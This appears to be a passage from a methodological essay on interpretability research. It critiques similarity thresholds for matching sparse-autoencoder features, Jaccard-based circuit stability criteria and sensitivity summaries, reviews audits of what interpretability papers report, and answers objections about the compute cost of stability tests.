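Two features usually count as shared if their cosine similarity is at least 0.7, which is far more than chance would produce in a large model. In GPT-2's 768 dimensions, the closest of 16,384 random vectors to a given direction typically has a cosine of about 0.15, so a match at 0.4 would already be strong evidence of a relationship. But 0.7 is too low to guarantee that two features have the same effect, which by Li's calculation requires a cosine of at least 0.87.

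The threshold also makes "the same feature" an inconsistent idea, because two features can both match a third without matching each other. A cosine of 0.7 is an angle of about 45.6 degrees. If features A and C are each at that angle from B, on opposite sides in the same plane, they are about 91 degrees apart. Researchers who group features across many runs by following chains of matches could therefore put nearly perpendicular directions in one group. Gerasimov and colleagues avoid this by comparing every run with a single anchor.

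Song and colleagues avoid a threshold by averaging similarities, but one average can hide large differences between dictionaries. The average is 0.8 whether every feature matches at 0.8 or half match perfectly and half match at 0.6. Plotting the share of features that match at each threshold would distinguish these cases without calculating any new similarities.

For circuits, Méloux and colleagues suggest calling a circuit stable if its average Jaccard index exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap resamples. They call this tentative, and their own circuits averaged 0.56. For two circuits of equal size, an index of 0.8 means that they share 89% of their edges. What this demands depends on the size of the circuit:

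- Two 7-edge circuits that differ in one edge score 0.75. If the resamples split evenly among three circuits that each differ from the others in one edge, the average is about 0.83, so the circuit passes although no single version of it appears in most resamples.
- Two circuits of 4,200 edges pass with more than 460 edges different.
- Two random circuits that each contain 90% of the model's edges score about 0.82, so they pass with no information at all.

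A circuit should have to beat random circuits of its own size as well as a fixed threshold. Using 100 resamples determines how precisely the analyst knows the average, but not how large the prompt set should be. More prompts usually make circuits more consistent, so the same method could fail on 100 prompts and pass on 10,000.

Methods for summarising sensitivity to settings can be misleading too. Barez and colleagues propose:

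(highest result − lowest result) / average result

Trying another setting can widen the range but never narrow it, so an analyst who tries twenty settings will tend to look worse than one who tries two. Yu and Kumbier's percentiles are less affected. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that thresholds in their framework may lack a theoretical basis and need calibration. The sensible way to calibrate a threshold is to apply the whole procedure to models with a known answer and see which value separates right findings from wrong ones.

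### What papers report

Two audits have checked what interpretability papers disclose, but neither counted seeds or intervals. Lin and Liu read ten well-known papers. None had a section on identification assumptions or tested whether such an assumption was false, although three included a partial sensitivity analysis. Five used a score such as faithfulness to support a causal claim without separating the two, and three more did so with caveats. One person coded the papers, and Lin and Liu chose them deliberately, so the counts do not describe the field as a whole.

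They then had two people code 30 papers from their titles and abstracts, which is weaker evidence than the ten full readings. The coders again found no such section, but an abstract would be unlikely to reveal one. Depending on how they resolved the coders' disagreements, 19 or 26 of the 30 papers substituted a score for an argument. The coders agreed only slightly more than chance would predict on how much the papers disclosed (kappa of 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

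Noël surveyed five papers that measure a feature's importance by ablation, and none reported the token at which it measured the effect. An earlier draft of Noël's paper used the peak token without saying so and concluded that causal importance is not a property of the feature. Noël retracted that conclusion after measuring every SAE at the same tokens. Barez and colleagues add that few comparisons of SAE designs have checked whether two designs differ more than two seeds of one design do.

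### Objections

A stable result can still be an artefact. The merged feature from earlier would recur in every run, and so would a probe that distinguishes AI text from human text by its final punctuation. Repeating an experiment only reveals errors that change between repetitions. The analyst has to ask what could produce the result if the claim were false, and then vary that. For the probe, this means testing new texts with the punctuation reversed, since more seeds would not expose the error. A randomised network can expose artefacts that come from the data or the method, but not ones that arise in training. Stability is still worth testing, because if a claim fails the test, the analyst does not have to explain why it is an artefact.

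Others object that exploratory work needs no test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* agrees, and excludes from its framework any work that aims to generate hypotheses. But a hypothesis from exploratory work can end up being reported as a finding. Yu and Kumbier point out a related problem. If an analyst finds one result unstable and moves on to a more stable one using the same data, the selection makes the second result look better than it is. They suggest holding back part of the data. A circuit researcher could set aside half of the prompts before looking at anything, explore freely with the rest, and run the chosen analysis once on the prompts set aside. This leaves less data for exploration but adds almost no computing time.

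The most practical objection is that stability tests take too much compute. Barez and colleagues concede that this may be true of a full evaluation in large studies. For circuits and probes, the added compute is modest, because a bootstrap can reuse stored activations and some null models, such as a random rotation of the activations at one layer, take a single forward pass or less. The 1/(B + 1) test is valid for any number of copies, and 20 copies are enough to reach the 0.05 level.

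SAEs take the most compute to test, because each new seed and each null model needs a new training run. However, one set of SAEs tests every feature in the dictionary, so the number of runs does not grow with the number of claims, and other teams can reuse the set if its makers publish the SAEs from different seeds. An analyst testing one feature can also train the SAEs one at a time and stop at the first miss, since a single failure rules out 59 out of 59. For a feature that returns half the time, this takes two runs on average.

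A team that has the resources for only three runs can still report those three. *PCS Workflow for Veridical Data Science in the Age of AI* (2025), which restates Yu and Kumbier's framework, recommends running stability checks as often as resources allow and recording each one. For example, the team could accurately report that a feature had a match in three of three runs, trained on the same text in the same order. A second team could then add its own runs to the count, which it could not do if the first team had reported only that the feature is real.
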